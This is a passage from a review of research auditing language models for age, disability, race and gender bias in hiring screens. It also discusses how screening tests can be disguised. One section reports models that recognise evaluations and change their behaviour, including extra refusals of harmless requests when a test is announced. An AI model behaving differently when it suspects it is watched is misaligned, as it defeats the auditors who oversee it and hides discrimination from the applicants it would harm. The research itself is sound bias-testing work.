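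A callback here means the model chose the applicant over the competitor. The base models called back older applicants at a rate 2.1 percentage points lower than younger ones. Post-training added another 3.6 points to this gap, which widened in eight of the ten models. All ten post-trained models chose older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training also changed the average results for race and gender, but those changes came largely from one or two unusual models.

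The table gives rounded age gaps for each model. "Weight on skills" is a regression coefficient measuring how strongly the model's choice depended on whether the applicant's skills matched the vacancy better than the competitor's.

| Model | Weight on skills, base | Weight on skills, post-trained | Age gap, base (points) | Age gap, post-trained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 2.96 | −3 | −1 |
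| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 3.01 | −6 | −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | 3.13 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | 2.37 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | 2.55 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | 3.29 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0 | −5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 2.83 | 0 | −10 |

The base versions of Granite 4, Moonlight and Nemotron Nano 3 had no age gap, but they hardly responded to skills either. A model that chooses almost regardless of the application cannot penalise anyone much for age. Post-training widened the age gap by an average of about 2 points in the upper half of the table, where the base models already responded clearly to skills, and by about 5 points in the lower half. Across all ten models, the average weight on skills grew 2.3-fold and the average age gap 2.7-fold.

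Some of the apparent new bias against older applicants is probably a by-product of models learning to use the information in an application. This cannot explain all of it, because GLM 4's age gap doubled while its weight on skills rose by only a third. In Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1, the age gap shrank even though the weight on skills rose, so post-training can make a model more responsive to skills without widening the age gap.

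Olmo 3's developer publishes intermediate versions of the model, so researchers can compare results across training stages. The age gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed in the two later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the weight on qualifications. Bone and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from a single model.

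After post-training, the average gap was 5.7 points. Because the models had to choose one of two applicants, callback rates averaged about 50%, so older applicants received roughly 11% fewer callbacks than younger ones. Neumark and colleagues found that American employers called back applicants aged about 50 roughly 18% less often than those aged about 30. The comparison is loose because an employer can reject everyone and these models could not. Post-training also lowered older applicants' results relative to younger ones' when the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, though only by 0.075 of a point, so the forced choice does not explain the effect of post-training.

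### A graduation year without a career

The example prompts in the study's appendix list a job title but no employment dates, so only the graduation year changed with age. A senior project engineer who graduated 36 years ago could have the same title and skills as one who graduated last year. The model might treat this as a sign of a slow career, and the gap would then reflect the extra-years problem as well as age. The youngest version, a senior engineer aged 22, is not very believable.

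Older applicants did better in an experiment that used résumés with full work histories. In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and score each one from 1 to 100 (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025). Scores rose with the applicant's age (a correlation of 0.27), and more steeply for men than for women. The model also made applicants younger and less experienced when the prompt gave a female name.

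The researchers did not vary age separately from the rest of the résumé, so this was not a correspondence test. Older applicants usually have more experience to list, which may have raised their scores. The two results are therefore compatible, because a model could raise scores for a long career and still lower them for an old graduation date when the résumé lacks that experience. Real older applicants' résumés usually show both a long career and an old graduation date, so neither study shows what the net effect would be.

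### Rejection by nearly every model

When one employer rejects an applicant because of age, applying to another helps less if both employers use models that make the same choices. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant in fewer than half of the trials.

By this definition, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%. The figure would have been about 1% if the ten models had each chosen independently at random, and about 50% if they had always made the same choice. Most of the increase came about because the post-trained models more consistently rejected the applicant with the weaker qualifications.

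The older and younger versions had the same qualifications, so the difference between age groups must come from something else. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. A modest age gap in each model can therefore make an older applicant nearly 40% more likely to be excluded almost everywhere.

These percentages do not estimate how many people AI would shut out of work, because each applicant faced a single competitor for a single vacancy, and someone who loses to a stronger candidate may win the next contest. The percentages also depend heavily on how the test is set up. When the models rated applicants individually, the exclusion rates for the eight groups ranged from 47% to 55%. The gap between groups is more dependable than the rates themselves, since it was larger after post-training under most of the cut-offs the researchers tried.

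### Asking models for their views on age

Asking models about age directly gives quite different results. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and on the opposite claim. The models responded to each claim 30 times in each of twelve languages, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Nine of the ten models favoured older workers overall. The abstract reports that all ten did, but the tenth favoured younger workers very slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

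The models could lean towards older workers without rating them as better. GPT-5.2, for example, disagreed with both claims, but more strongly with the one in favour of younger workers. It averaged −1.47 on that claim and −0.91 on the claim in favour of older workers. The second score is published as +0.91 because the researchers reversed its sign so that a negative score would always favour older workers, which makes the overall score −0.28.

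Seven of the other models also disagreed with both claims on average. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral about the claim for older workers, and only Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it. Guey and colleagues interpret the positive scores as weak support for older workers, but those scores are consistent with their overall averages only if positive scores represent disagreement.

A model can reject generalisations about age and still choose fewer older applicants. Post-training often teaches models to reject stereotypes, and an opinion question about age raises the subject directly. The hiring prompt indicates age only through the graduation year, which is one of a dozen details. The model may treat an old degree as a sign of outdated training without saying anything about older people.

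The contrast may also come partly from the choice of models, since no model appears in both studies. A researcher could check this by giving the same models both the opinion question and the hiring task.

The wording of a question can also push the answer towards younger workers. In *Over 45 and looking for a job*, an article for the University of Melbourne, Blackham (2026) describes posing as a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asking ChatGPT which age group to hire. ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 30 and 30 to 45. When Blackham asked again some months later, it answered "30s–50s". The exchange illustrates how age stereotypes can enter a job advertisement before anyone applies, but two answers to a question that invited an age limit are not enough to measure how often this happens.

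### The disability penalty in 29 models

Tests for disability discrimination have covered more models and used longer texts. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. They generated résumés for 177 American occupations, with dated jobs, education and descriptions of past work. After each résumé's opening statement, they inserted a block that gave the applicant's gender and race and said whether the applicant had a disability, without naming it.

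Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants who differed in qualifications and often in these characteristics too. A regression separated the effect of each difference. Varying the qualifications made it possible to express the disability penalty in terms of education or experience, which can't be done when the candidates are otherwise identical.

Reporting a disability lowered an applicant's odds of selection by about 6% on average in the post-trained models. In a thousand choices between a disabled applicant and an otherwise equal applicant without a disability, the disabled applicant would be selected about 483 times. The effect varied considerably between models, and some favoured disabled applicants. By contrast, every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black applicants.

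The penalty was larger in some circumstances:

- For applicants with no work experience, it was about 11%, compared with 7% for the others. Their résumés also contained no information about general skills, because the researchers had put that information in the job descriptions.
- In occupations with the largest share of disabled workers it was about 9%, compared with about 4% in those with the smallest share. A model used for those jobs would affect more disabled applicants as well as penalising each one more.

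Wang and colleagues compared each of ten post-trained models with its base version and found that the disability penalty was 152% larger after post-training. In an earlier version of the paper with 27 models, they reported an increase of 171%, so the precise figure depends on which models the study includes.

The 152% increase was smaller than the increase in the weight on any qualification, which ranged from 235% to 352%. The first three rows of the table show how each characteristic changed the log odds of selection in the ten matched pairs. The last two rows are calculated from those three.

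| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a disability | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 |
| Education needed to offset the disability penalty | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Experience needed to offset the disability penalty | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |

Post-training therefore increased the effect of disability on the outcome, but reduced it relative to the effect of qualifications. As with age, the base models are a poor standard of fairness because their choices were close to random. By contrast, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by about 400%, more than the weight on any qualification, so post-training increased the effect of gender and race even relative to qualifications.

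### How the penalty compares with that of employers

Wang and colleagues compare the 6% penalty they found in language models with Lippens and colleagues' pooled estimate for employers, which was 41% fewer positive responses. They conclude that language models reduce the penalty "by an order of magnitude". They also cite an accounting experiment by Ameri and colleagues, in which the difference was 26%, and the models' penalty looks much smaller than that too.

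The direction of this difference is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The employers mostly read about a particular condition, such as blindness or a spinal cord injury, while the models saw only that the applicant had reported some disability. An employer might react as mildly as the models did to a statement that vague.

The models also had to choose one of two applicants, whereas most employers in the field experiments rejected both. A strict cut-off can widen the gap between groups, so it would be fairer to compare the employers with models that score the same résumés one at a time and pass only the best few.

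### Does the training data explain the penalty?

Wang and colleagues suggest that post-training benefits women and Black applicants but not disabled ones because its data contain less about disability than about gender or race. They examined the safety-related part of the post-training data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. Of 110,295 examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race.

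The shortfall in disability examples was larger in more relevant material. Examples about how people perceive or treat a group were 22% less common for disability than for gender, and 33% less common than for race. For examples that argued for a group's equal standing, the gaps were 34% and 40%.

The researchers also changed one applicant's description from non-disabled to disabled, or changed the gender or race instead, and measured how far each change moved the model's internal state towards choosing that applicant. By the final layer, post-training had shifted the effect of being female or Black in the applicant's favour, and the effect of being disabled slightly against them. This shows where the difference appears in the model's computation, but not which training examples caused it.

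Lack of data is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison involves only three groups, and disability differs from race and gender in many other ways. For example, a disability can affect whether someone can do a particular job, and the law requires employers to make accommodations. The results also do not consistently follow the amount of data. Race had more of the relevant examples than gender, but across the 20 post-trained models the advantage for women was larger than the advantage for Black applicants.

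Missing examples might explain why post-training failed to create an advantage for disabled applicants, but not obviously why the penalty grew. A direct test would be to train copies of the same base model on different amounts of material about disability and then repeat the hiring task. Outsiders could do this with Olmo 3, but not with models whose training data are secret.

### Disclosing, denying or declining to answer

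Application forms often let candidates decline to say whether they have a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested whether declining protects them. Their prompts described three candidates with the same name, gender and race, and stated that they had similar qualifications. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported none and one did not want to answer. Five fairly small models had to pick one of the three for jobs in 16 occupations.

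All five models most often picked the candidate who reported no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the reverse. Applicants therefore cannot count on declining to answer being treated as neutral, and whether it is safer than disclosing a disability depends on the model.

The experiment shows the direction of a preference better than its strength, because the candidates differed only in their answer about disability and the model had to choose one. The prompt also drew attention to disability by including a long definition of it. A model that almost always chooses the non-disabled candidate here might rarely base its choice on disability when candidates' qualifications differ, as in Wang and colleagues' test.

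### Awards that lower a CV's ranking

Applicants can also reveal a disability through their achievements. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how a chatbot responds to this, in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They took a real graduate student's CV and added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a discussion panel and membership of a student organisation. All four additions referred to disability in general or to one of five conditions: depression, autism, blindness, deafness or cerebral palsy.

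GPT-4 then ranked each enhanced CV against the original for a student research job at a software company. The enhanced CV should have ranked first every time, because it contained everything in the original plus four more achievements. It did so in only a quarter of 60 trials, according to the University of Washington (2024), where the researchers worked.

The researchers then customised the chatbot with instructions to avoid bias against disabled people and to apply principles of disability justice. The enhanced CV now won 37 of the 60 trials, but the improvement was uneven. The autism version won three of its ten trials, and the depression version still won only two.

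All 60 trials used one person's CV and one vacancy, so they provide little evidence about other applicants. The additions also suggest involvement in diversity work, and GPT-4 may have reacted to that as well as to disability. One of its explanations cited an "additional focus on DEI and personal challenges" as a drawback of the depression version, which mentioned no challenges. Extra length does not explain the result, because Glazko and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not penalise additional awards unrelated to disability.

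### What models write about disabled candidates

A model can also affect a disabled applicant through the text it writes, because a recruiter who reads a summary full of doubts may reject someone the model scored fairly. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or a software developer. The disabled candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or Indian caste. A baseline profile gave none of these characteristics.

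The researchers looked for eight kinds of harmful content in the 2,820 conversations, including doubting a disabled candidate's competence, treating them as an inspiration, and valuing them mainly for their contribution to diversity. Three of the researchers and four outside experts refined the definitions. The researchers checked a language model's labels against their own, then used the model to label most of the conversations.

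At least one kind of harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the baseline conversations. Four widely used content-moderation tools flagged none of the conversations. Such tools mainly detect hostile language, and much of the harmful content was outwardly polite. For example, Gemini 2.5 suggested that an autistic developer might be "someone who writes bug-free code".

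The gap between 99.7% and 43.3% probably overstates how differently the models treat the two groups. Several of the eight harms are defined in terms of disability, so they can hardly occur when the profile doesn't mention one. The baseline also consists of only 60 conversations. One of the harms, presenting technology as a way to overcome a disability, may include a manager wondering whether a blind developer could use the company's tools with a screen reader. That question could be demeaning or could start a useful discussion about accommodations, depending on who asks it and when.

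Phutane and colleagues did not measure whom the models would hire. Some of the stereotypes they found, such as the flawless autistic programmer, could even help a candidate get the job. A model can therefore show a low callback gap and still write demeaning summaries of candidates, so the two need separate tests.

### Models tested without the hiring product

All three studies that had models choose between candidates found an average penalty for disability. They signalled disability in different ways, so one badly chosen signal is unlikely to have produced the result. The age penalty appeared in all ten post-trained models, but the evidence comes from a single study with very short profiles. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution (2026)*, a review of research on AI in hiring, calls disability bias "underexamined", and age bias is too.

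Researchers obtained almost all of these results by prompting models directly. Glazko and colleagues used ChatGPT, which recruiters can also use, but none of the studies tested specialised hiring software. Such software might remove graduation years or withhold an applicant's answer about disability, but the awards on Glazko and colleagues' CVs would still reach the model.

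## When the model recognises the test

A correspondence test works only if the employer believes the applicants are real. An employer who suspects an experiment may throw the applications away or treat them with unusual care, and either response hides how the employer treats ordinary applicants. Field experimenters therefore word the paired applications differently and send each employer very few. Testers of AI screeners often skip these precautions, and many show a model several résumés that differ in a single line, a set that no employer would receive by chance.

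Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to act on it. If a model recognises a hiring test but still scores the candidates as usual, its recognition does not affect the result.

A model that does change its behaviour when it recognises a test could distort the result. It may behave better than usual, so the tester finds no age gap even though older applicants would face one in ordinary use. Or the test may show a gap that doesn't exist in ordinary use, because a model trained to avoid discrimination might overcorrect when a prompt seems to be about age and favour the older candidate. Li and colleagues add that some models may behave worse in a test because they detect that their actions in a simulation have no consequences.

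### Identical candidates and disguised ones

Tests of language models have produced conflicting results on whether the models favour or penalise minority applicants. FairFund-Bench, a benchmark by Martin Lukk in which models allocate charitable aid, suggests one possible reason. The same models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. The disparities were several times larger when the test was disguised, as one would expect if models recognise an obvious test and behave well in it.

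In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They combined 12 basic profiles in each field with 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four applications, with ties allowed.

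Afterwards, in a new session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. One version of the question was open-ended, and the other offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias".

| What the model received | All four tied | Called a fairness test (open question) | Called a fairness test (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
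| One profile under four names, one from each racial group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One profile under four names from the same group, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Four different profiles, names from four racial groups (disguised) | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Four different profiles, names from the same group | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| A single application | – | 0% | 10–96%, depending on the model |

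A tester who used only the sets in the first row would have reported that the models were perfectly fair. But a tie was the correct answer for those sets, because the four profiles were identical and the prompt allowed equal ranks for equally deserving candidates. The models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so ties were not specific to race.

Recognising the test may still have contributed to the ties. The sets with different hobbies might have shown whether it did if the models had treated them as ordinary requests, but the models' responses described them as fairness tests just as often. Identical profiles and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by telling a model that a set of four different profiles is a fairness test and checking whether the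 rankings change.

The evidence on race and gender therefore comes from the other formats, and it shows very little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in three fields and three formats. None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher than White applicants' on the five-point scale, and the two groups' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

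In the disguised hiring rankings, the difference between Black and White applicants initially had an interval from −0.15 to +0.20 rank positions. After seeing this result, the researchers decided to add another 600 sets, but they fixed the margin for comparison before collecting them. The combined result excluded a difference larger than about 0.05 positions, which is smaller than the largest ranking penalty in FairFund-Bench, 0.067. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of that size.

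A test with disparities planted in the triage rankings showed similar limits on what the method can detect. The analysis recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05, about the size of the effects in dispute, from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against a large racial bias that appears only when the test is disguised, at least in hiring and in these five models, but weaker evidence against a small one.

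### Where a candidate is listed

The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as their race or gender. In the disguised rankings, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions, equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking in nine. This gain was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the results don't show that position mattered more.

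This position effect did not bias the demographic comparisons, because each racial group appeared in each position equally often. Balancing the order in a test does not remove the effect for real applicants. If an employer's software passes applications to the model in order of arrival, people who apply early get a small advantage. If it sorts them by something related to age, such as years of experience, the position effect could put one age group at a disadvantage. A tester therefore needs to know how the employer's system orders the candidates.

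Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out rankings that forbid ties, to avoid the problem Chen and Xiao had with forced choices. But some hiring tools force an order, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing an order may have caused part of the reversal in FairFund-Bench.

### Finding out whether a model has noticed

The recognition rate for the disguised rankings in the table was either 2% or 70%, depending only on how the researchers asked. The 70% from the multiple-choice question is clearly inflated, because models chose the fairness answer even more often (74%) when all four names came from the same group and there was no racial or gender contrast to find.

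The open question is a better guide, but a model asked about a request in a new session may infer a purpose that had no influence on its ranking. The researchers also scored the open answers with a keyword rule they had not validated independently.

Li and colleagues found similar problems when they showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. When asked, the models could usually tell the two apart. Depending on the model, they gave a test transcript a higher "test" score than an ordinary one 76% to 89% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the wording of the question sometimes changed the answer completely. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the interaction's motive, yet its score was above 0.89 out of 1 when asked about the same transcripts' origin.

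Scores also varied among the ordinary transcripts used for comparison. In a separate analysis of these transcripts, which model had written the replies explained about 11% of the variation. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those from one Claude model as most like ordinary use. A tester who asks whether invented résumés look like a test should therefore ask the same question about real applications and report both rates.

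Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found an internal signal in each that separated test questions from ordinary chats reasonably well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers to test questions gave no hint of awareness, and the strength of the signal did not usefully predict which answers would mention a test. The absence of such a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model has not distinguished a test from an ordinary chat.

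The internal signal was already present in the base versions of the two Olmo 3 models that the researchers examined, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. This suggests that a model can learn what tests look like from ordinary text, before anyone trains it to behave well in them. But the signal may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions and casual chats differ in many ways besides their purpose.

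### Larger gaps with realistic prompts

Many hiring tests give the model a résumé and little information about the employer, then ask for a decision. Karvonen and Marks compared such prompts with more realistic ones in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

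With the simple prompt, four open models invited Black and White versions of the candidates at nearly the same rates. The researchers then added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across the main comparisons was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

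One possible explanation is that the model recognises the test. A bare résumé with a warning about discrimination looks like a bias test, while several paragraphs from Meta's careers page make the request look like real work. If a model suppresses a preference when a prompt looks like a test, the preference would appear with the realistic prompt.

Other results fit this account less well. When the commercial models had to give brief reasoning before their answer, the gap disappeared even with Meta's details in the prompt. It returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Neither change obviously makes the request look more or less like a test. The reasoning doesn't help explain these results, because it never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity.

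A model may also respond to test-like wording without recognising that it is being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely each model was to use each pronoun. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction. In most of the models, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another on average, making "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

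Gao and Kreiss see no need for evaluation awareness to explain the shift. Texts that resemble bias tests may simply contain different pronouns from other texts, and a model that has learned this pattern will reproduce it. However, their experiment cannot rule out awareness. Some of the shift may also come from the wording of the prompt, because asking for a "gendered pronoun" differs from asking for the first word that comes to mind.

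The third possibility is that the company details really change how the model judges candidates. The most obvious cause would be the passages about diversity on Meta's page, but removing them left gaps of a similar size. Mistral Small was also stricter with the realistic prompt, accepting 40% of candidates compared with 87% with the simple one, and gaps can be larger when acceptance rates are near 50%. This probably explains only part of the increase. A rough calculation with the bell curve suggests that, if the model's underlying preference had stayed the same, the stricter standard would have widened a gap of 2 points to about 4, well short of the 11 observed.

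If a test with a simple prompt found no gap, that result was misleading if the model was hiding a preference. If context creates the gap instead, the result was correct for the simple prompt but does not carry over to the employer's prompt.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

One way to distinguish these explanations is to announce the test and see what changes. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Leakage* by asking models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. They also told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates tended to fall on the side of the good cause, even though the user had asked for the most accurate number.

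The researchers then began the prompt with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This reduced the bias in almost all the models they tested. The bias nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling a model that it is being evaluated can therefore hide a bias or produce the opposite one.

Betley and colleagues argue that the original bias was therefore unlikely to come from models recognising the test on their own, since the announcement would then have added no information. This is plausible, although a model might rate a test as likely without being certain. The announcement may also work as a warning to be careful, apart from any information it adds.

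*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these effects in a safety experiment that added short notes to requests in English and five Indian languages. When the note announced a scored safety evaluation, four models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often than without a note. A note saying only that responses were logged for service quality raised refusals by 2.5 points. The evaluation announcement also raised refusals of harmless requests by 3.9 points, a mild overcorrection.

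However, telling a model that it is being tested is a much stronger cue than the model's own suspicion. Knecht and co-authors, cited by Garg and colleagues, found that the awareness models expressed in their own words had only a limited effect on their behaviour. These experiments show that models can change their behaviour when they know about a test, but not how often this happens in an unannounced hiring test.

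A tester could check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour by stating, in a random half of the prompts in an age test, that the model is being tested. If the age gap shrinks in that half, the model can suppress it, and the gap in the other half is the better estimate for ordinary use. If the gap stays the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the test even in the unannounced prompts. Repeating the experiment with a disguised version would help to distinguish these explanations.

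### How to disguise a comparison

A disguised test never shows the model the same career twice in one prompt. The tester uses different résumés and moves the ages between them from one conversation to the next. The simplest version needs two résumés, A and B, and four prompts:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Résumé A, aged 33 | Résumé B, aged 58 |
| 2 | Résumé A, aged 58 | Résumé B, aged 33 |
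| 3 | Résumé B, aged 33 | Résumé A, aged 58 |
| 4 | Résumé B, aged 58 | Résumé A, aged 33 |

A model that always prefers résumé A, or always picks the first candidate on the list, picks the younger candidate twice and the older one twice. If the model otherwise behaves consistently, only a preference about age can produce an uneven split. Vohra and Ravikiran used a larger, similar design with four profiles of different quality and four racial groups.

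Using résumés with different content makes the test less precise, because differences in quality can hide the effect of age. Suppose a model gives résumé A 70 points and résumé B 64, then subtracts 3 points from whichever candidate is older. Résumé A wins all four comparisons, so the results don't reveal the penalty. If the model gives résumé B 68 points instead, the younger candidate wins every time. The most informative pairs therefore have different content but nearly equal quality, and a tester can find them by first having the model score all the résumés without an age signal.

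Vohra and Ravikiran's figures show how much sensitivity can be lost by disguising the test. Each model rated 480 single applications in hiring and ranked 600 in disguised sets. The smallest detectable difference between Black and White applicants was about 0.05 standard deviations with the ratings and about 0.22 with the first round of disguised rankings. Collecting five times as many sets roughly halved the width of the interval.

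A mistake in assigning the profiles can also create a false gap. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points below White ones, but the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. Once the researchers corrected for this, the change in wording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

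Scoring each application in its own conversation avoids most of these problems. The model sees only one candidate, so it has no one to compare them with. When asked the open question, no model described a single application as a fairness test. Gao and Kreiss suggest mixing unrelated filler items into bias tests, as psychologists do with human participants. Fillers can help when a model sees several candidates in one prompt, but they make no difference across separate conversations if the model keeps no memory of them. If the employer's system ranks several candidates together, the tester needs the disguised version as well as the single scores.

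### Whether age and disability tests are easier to spot

Both hiring studies signalled only race and gender, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to age and disability. An age test has the advantage that a 58-year-old clerk and a 33-year-old clerk can have careers of different lengths, so they look like two different people even side by side.

But different careers bring back the extra-years problem. The versions that control best for experience list the same jobs and change only the graduation year, which makes them the easiest to recognise as a test in a side-by-side comparison. Putting each version in a separate conversation removes most of this conflict, although an implausible candidate, such as Bone and colleagues' 22-year-old senior engineer, could still reveal the test.

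Their design was otherwise fairly well disguised, because the two applicants in each prompt had different careers. The age penalty they found is therefore unlikely to result from the model recognising a matched pair, though such short profiles may look artificial for other reasons.

Disability tests are probably easier to spot, because few real applicants disclose a disability. Wang and colleagues stated gender, race and disability status in a kind of block that real résumés seldom contain, and a bias test would vary these same characteristics. If the models recognised the test and overcorrected, the penalty for disability in ordinary use could be larger than the 6% the researchers measured, and the advantages for women and Black applicants could be smaller.

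Kamruzzaman and Kim's test was even easier to recognise, with its three near-identical candidates and long definition of disability, yet all five models favoured the non-disabled candidate. If the models did recognise the test, doing so did not remove the preference. However, these were fairly small models, and larger ones might react differently.

A tester can make a disclosure less conspicuous by putting it where a real applicant might, such as in a request for captions at the interview. That request also signals a possible cost to the employer, so the other candidate needs an equally ordinary request, perhaps for a particular interview time. Comparing the caption request with an explicit statement of disability would show whether the penalty depends on how obvious the disclosure is. The results could also differ because the request conveys something else about the candidate, so the tester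 would need to repeat the comparison with and without announcing the test.

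## What hidden training data and model updates do to the conclusions

Most developers of commercial language models keep their training data secret, and they often replace a model within a year or so. A tester can still measure a callback gap in such a model, but it is much harder to explain the gap or predict whether the next version will have it.

### The same question to fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put the same hiring question to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies and made up four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model saw one applicant at a time and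 answered "yes" or "no" to whether that applicant should get a phone interview. The table gives six of the results.

| Model | Released | Said yes | Gap in favour of White-sounding names (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
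| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four had no clear gap, although two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

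GPT-3.5-turbo's test result stands regardless of what was in the model's training data. Of the 1,396 pairs in which the model accepted only one applicant, it accepted the one with the White-sounding name in 953 and the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The applications differed only in the names, so the names changed the answers. Similarly, if a screener rejects a clerk because of a 1986 graduation date, the clerk loses an interview whatever text the model learned from.

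The training data matters for explaining why GPT-3.5-turbo showed this preference. The model could have learned it from ordinary writing about work, from its post-training examples or from published accounts of discrimination experiments, and any of these could have produced the same figures of 953 and 443. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later models differ because post-training changed. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, and those models' answers cannot show whether post-training or something else caused the difference.

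Forecasts are also less reliable. Applying the GPT-3.5-turbo result to GPT-4o-mini would have predicted the wrong direction. Even for one model, a result may not hold in other applications. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these systems, compares the problem to omitted variable bias. If a researcher's sample is more likely than other text to have been in the training data, and the model does better on text it was trained on, results from the sample will overstate how well the model performs elsewhere.

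### How much of a trend there is

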